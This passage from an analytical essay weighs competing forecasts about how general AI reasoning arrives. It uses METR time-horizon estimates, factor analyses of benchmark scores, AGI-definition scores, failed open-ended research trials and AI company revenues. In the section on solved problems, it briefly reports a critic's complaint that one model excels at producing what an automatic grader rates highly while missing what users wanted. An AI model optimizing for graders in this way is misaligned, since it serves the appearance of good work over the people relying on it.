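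METR warned that its original tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring of 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

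In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the tasks models can handle in real research are much shorter than the benchmarks imply, and that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected. Staff may give models harder jobs as the models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Even so, Bensinger's argument would lead us to expect a large gap between tidy and messy tasks in systems that don't yet reason generally.

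In a November 2026 report on Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI that does AI research. The evidence includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, and some key findings are redacted, so outsiders can't check them.

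If the estimate is right, it closely matches Christiano's prediction that AI would make people and AI together twice as good at AI research before it replaced the people. This would be a change of pace rather than a jump. Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could see it happening. METR apparently can, but only with access to a company's private data.

### One ability behind many scores

Pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others, and factor analysis estimates how much of that pattern a single hidden ability could explain. Suppose such an ability correlates at 0.9 with scores in mathematics, 0.8 with law and 0.7 with biology, and nothing else connects the three subjects. Scores in mathematics and law should then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, those in mathematics and biology at 0.63, and those in law and biology at 0.56.

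Factor analysis starts with the correlations between the tests and works back to the numbers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The square of each number is the share of the variation in that test that the hidden ability explains, and these shares average about 65% here. If no single ability can reproduce the correlations well, the researcher adds a second one and tries again.

Studies differ on how many factors are needed to explain the variation in language models' scores. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a single factor that explained 85% of the variation. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fit better: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Both studies are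 older than the models discussed here. Many entries on public leaderboards are also adapted copies of the same few models, so the 1,232 models amount to far fewer independent cases.

Even a single factor wouldn't prove a single mechanism. Countries that win many Olympic medals in swimming also tend to win many in fencing, mostly because they are large and rich. Similarly, some companies spend hundreds of times as much on training language models as others do. Suppose chemistry and law depend on entirely separate parts of a network, but both parts improve with more data and computing power. If differences in training explain 90% of the variation in each score, the two scores will still have a correlation of 0.9.

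Researchers could separate these explanations with experiments that change one thing at a time, but not with leaderboard correlations. They could train a model further on chemistry alone and check whether it gets better at geology, or compare models that had the same amount of training.

If more training improves every subject at once, though, the subjects will reach human level at similar times even without a single mechanism behind them. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering on Epoch's scale, and that Fable 5.1 led in software engineering with 167. If the mathematics and software scales are comparable, Astra's software skills were about five months behind its mathematics at the usual rate of progress. That gap is much smaller than the one between AlphaFold and useful models of cells, which still don't exist years later.

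### Ten abilities and one zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To find gaps in an AI's abilities, it scores ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, taken from a theory that psychologists developed over a century of testing people.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
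|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten abilities improved in about two and a half years, and three didn't. The weakest is the ability to keep what one learns from experience. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain that a model's parameters are frozen after training, so it starts each session without having learned anything from the last. A model can imitate memory by keeping a long record of the current session, much as the Provider Adapter does for a game, but they think this is impractical over weeks or months. They expect ordinary research to close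 most of the other gaps, but think this one needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024.

Such an uneven profile can still be consistent with joint arrival across the sciences, because every science needs memory. Forgetting every failed experiment overnight would hold back a chemist as much as a geologist. If memory is the last missing part, its absence delays all the sciences together, and its arrival would help them all at once. The uneven profile could then cause a sharp crossing, through the same mechanism that made scores on ARC-AGI-3 rise so quickly.

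The total of 57% is harder to defend than the separate scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no natural way to weight them. Other equally reasonable weights could always have produced a very different combined score.

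GPT-5's overall score depends heavily on the weights. It would be 32% if storing memories counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, 63% if storing memories counted for nothing, and zero if a system were only as good as its weakest ability. But GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 in every row of the table, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The weights can change the ranking when each model is stronger in a different area, as with Astra in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software.

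Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that AI probably won't pass through a stage of being broadly like a person. They expect it to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside failures that few people would have. If so, AI won't pass human level on any single day, and the sharp-crossing claim has to be about particular abilities or jobs. This is a smaller problem for Bensinger than it seems, since he already rejects the idea of a single human level.

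Their argument is also compatible with the single-target claim, because one mechanism could produce very uneven results if it had excellent data on some subjects, poor visual perception and no memory. They warn that neither one absurd mistake nor success on one kind of test proves whether a system has general intelligence. That warning applies to both Astra's games and its blunders.

### Solved problems and rejected research

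The clearest unevenness in 2026 is between work with a definite answer and work without one. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of the original set in July 2025. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

Open-ended research went much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went about as badly.

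Two projects are a very small sample, and NeurIPS rejects most submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also used older models than the one that finished FrontierMath. But newer models have had similar trouble. In METR's November update, METR's staff scored new tests of AI that models had designed, and considered none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

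One explanation is how models are trained. Developers let a model attempt a task many times and reinforce whatever works. This is easy when a computer can check the answer, but nobody can quickly check whether a research question was worth asking. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an automatic grader would rate highly. One might expect a model that had learned general reasoning to apply it to work that is hard to check as well as work that is easy to check.

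Some skills do carry over. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated robot, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and beat most systems built for that purpose. The figures come from a commercial product launch, and a simulated robot's mistakes have no physical consequences. But a general model beating specialists at their own task is evidence for a single method, and there is not yet evidence of that kind from surgery.

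Anthropic also says that Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, found a new way to predict the structure of capsids, the protein shells that can deliver gene therapies. It accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted. If outside biologists confirm this, a general system would have produced a narrow scientific tool, which reverses the order people usually expect.

### What customers pay for

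The no-precursor claim is about use, so revenue is a fair test of it. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure near $70 billion in late September 2026. A Reuters source put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. The Axios and Reuters figures are uncertain, but each would have to be about 200 times too high for the true revenue to fall below the $320 million that Christiano's example allowed a programming assistant after five doublings.

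Companies began to earn money from these systems long before the systems could do whole jobs. In October 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) described a test of AI agents on freelance projects such as product design and data analysis. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on only 2.5% of the projects. In the same year, OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded $20 billion. Customers were evidently buying help with parts of jobs, with workers such as clerks checking the output and fixing the mistakes.

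Revenue can exaggerate usefulness, because companies also pay for experiments that fail. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profits stayed at 37%.

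The gap between activity and results is clearest in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. More code doesn't help much if people still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade someone to use it.

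The reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about 0.1 per cent of world output. This falls far short of Christiano's four-year test, and someone who defines "much practical use" as transforming the economy can still say that nothing has met the definition. But it is more than most new technologies have earned within four years of reaching the public, and AI may already be speeding up its own development. The no-precursor claim can therefore hold only under an extremely demanding definition of practical use.

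### What would now count as general reasoning

In 2021, Bensinger said that MuZero and a Tesla on Autopilot weren't reasoning about messy physical surroundings at all, and he doubted that GPT-3 was. That is harder to say of the models of late 2026. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how Fable 5.2 turned a small programmable keypad into a games console. There were apparently no public instructions, so the model read the code of two applications that control the keypad, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games. The blog calls the model "almost" AGI, under a definition limited to intellectual work on a computer.

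Bensinger could fairly reply that a keypad is a simple device whose behaviour is set entirely by its code. A better test would apply Kirgis and colleagues' method outside computer science. Researchers in chemistry, geology, metallurgy and several other fields would supply questions that they had answered but not yet published. The same model would work on all of them for several months, with ordinary equipment and a technician who does only what the model asks. It would have to deal with the usual practical problems, such as leaking pumps and mixed-up samples. Experts would then judge its results alongside those of doctoral students, without knowing which were which.

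The pattern over successive models would be more informative than any single result. If models passed in chemistry for years while failing in geology, even with unlimited access to geology texts, that would be evidence against the joint-arrival claim. If they failed everywhere one year and passed nearly everywhere the next, Bensinger would be right that there is a threshold. If the share of results that experts accepted rose from 10% to 20% to 35%, Christiano would be right that the crossing is gradual.

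We can judge the no-precursor claim without waiting for this test, because much practical use came before general reasoning whether or not the models of 2026 have the machinery for it. If they do, that machinery arrived while companies were selling weaker versions for billions of dollars, and nobody can say which version had it first. If they don't, systems without general reasoning have become one of the fastest-growing businesses in history. Bensinger's narrower forecast still holds, because no narrow system has yet matched scientists or heart surgeons.

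Frontier models therefore weaken the broad no-precursor claim more than any earlier case. They give the joint-arrival claim its best support from AI, since one model improves in many subjects within months, though mostly in work that a computer can check. ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath support the sharp-crossing claim for single tests, but Epoch's index weakens it for general ability up to September 2026, and METR's estimate of faster progress makes the months after that less predictable. Frontier models barely affect the single-target claim, because a common factor in the scores could come from either a common mechanism or common training.
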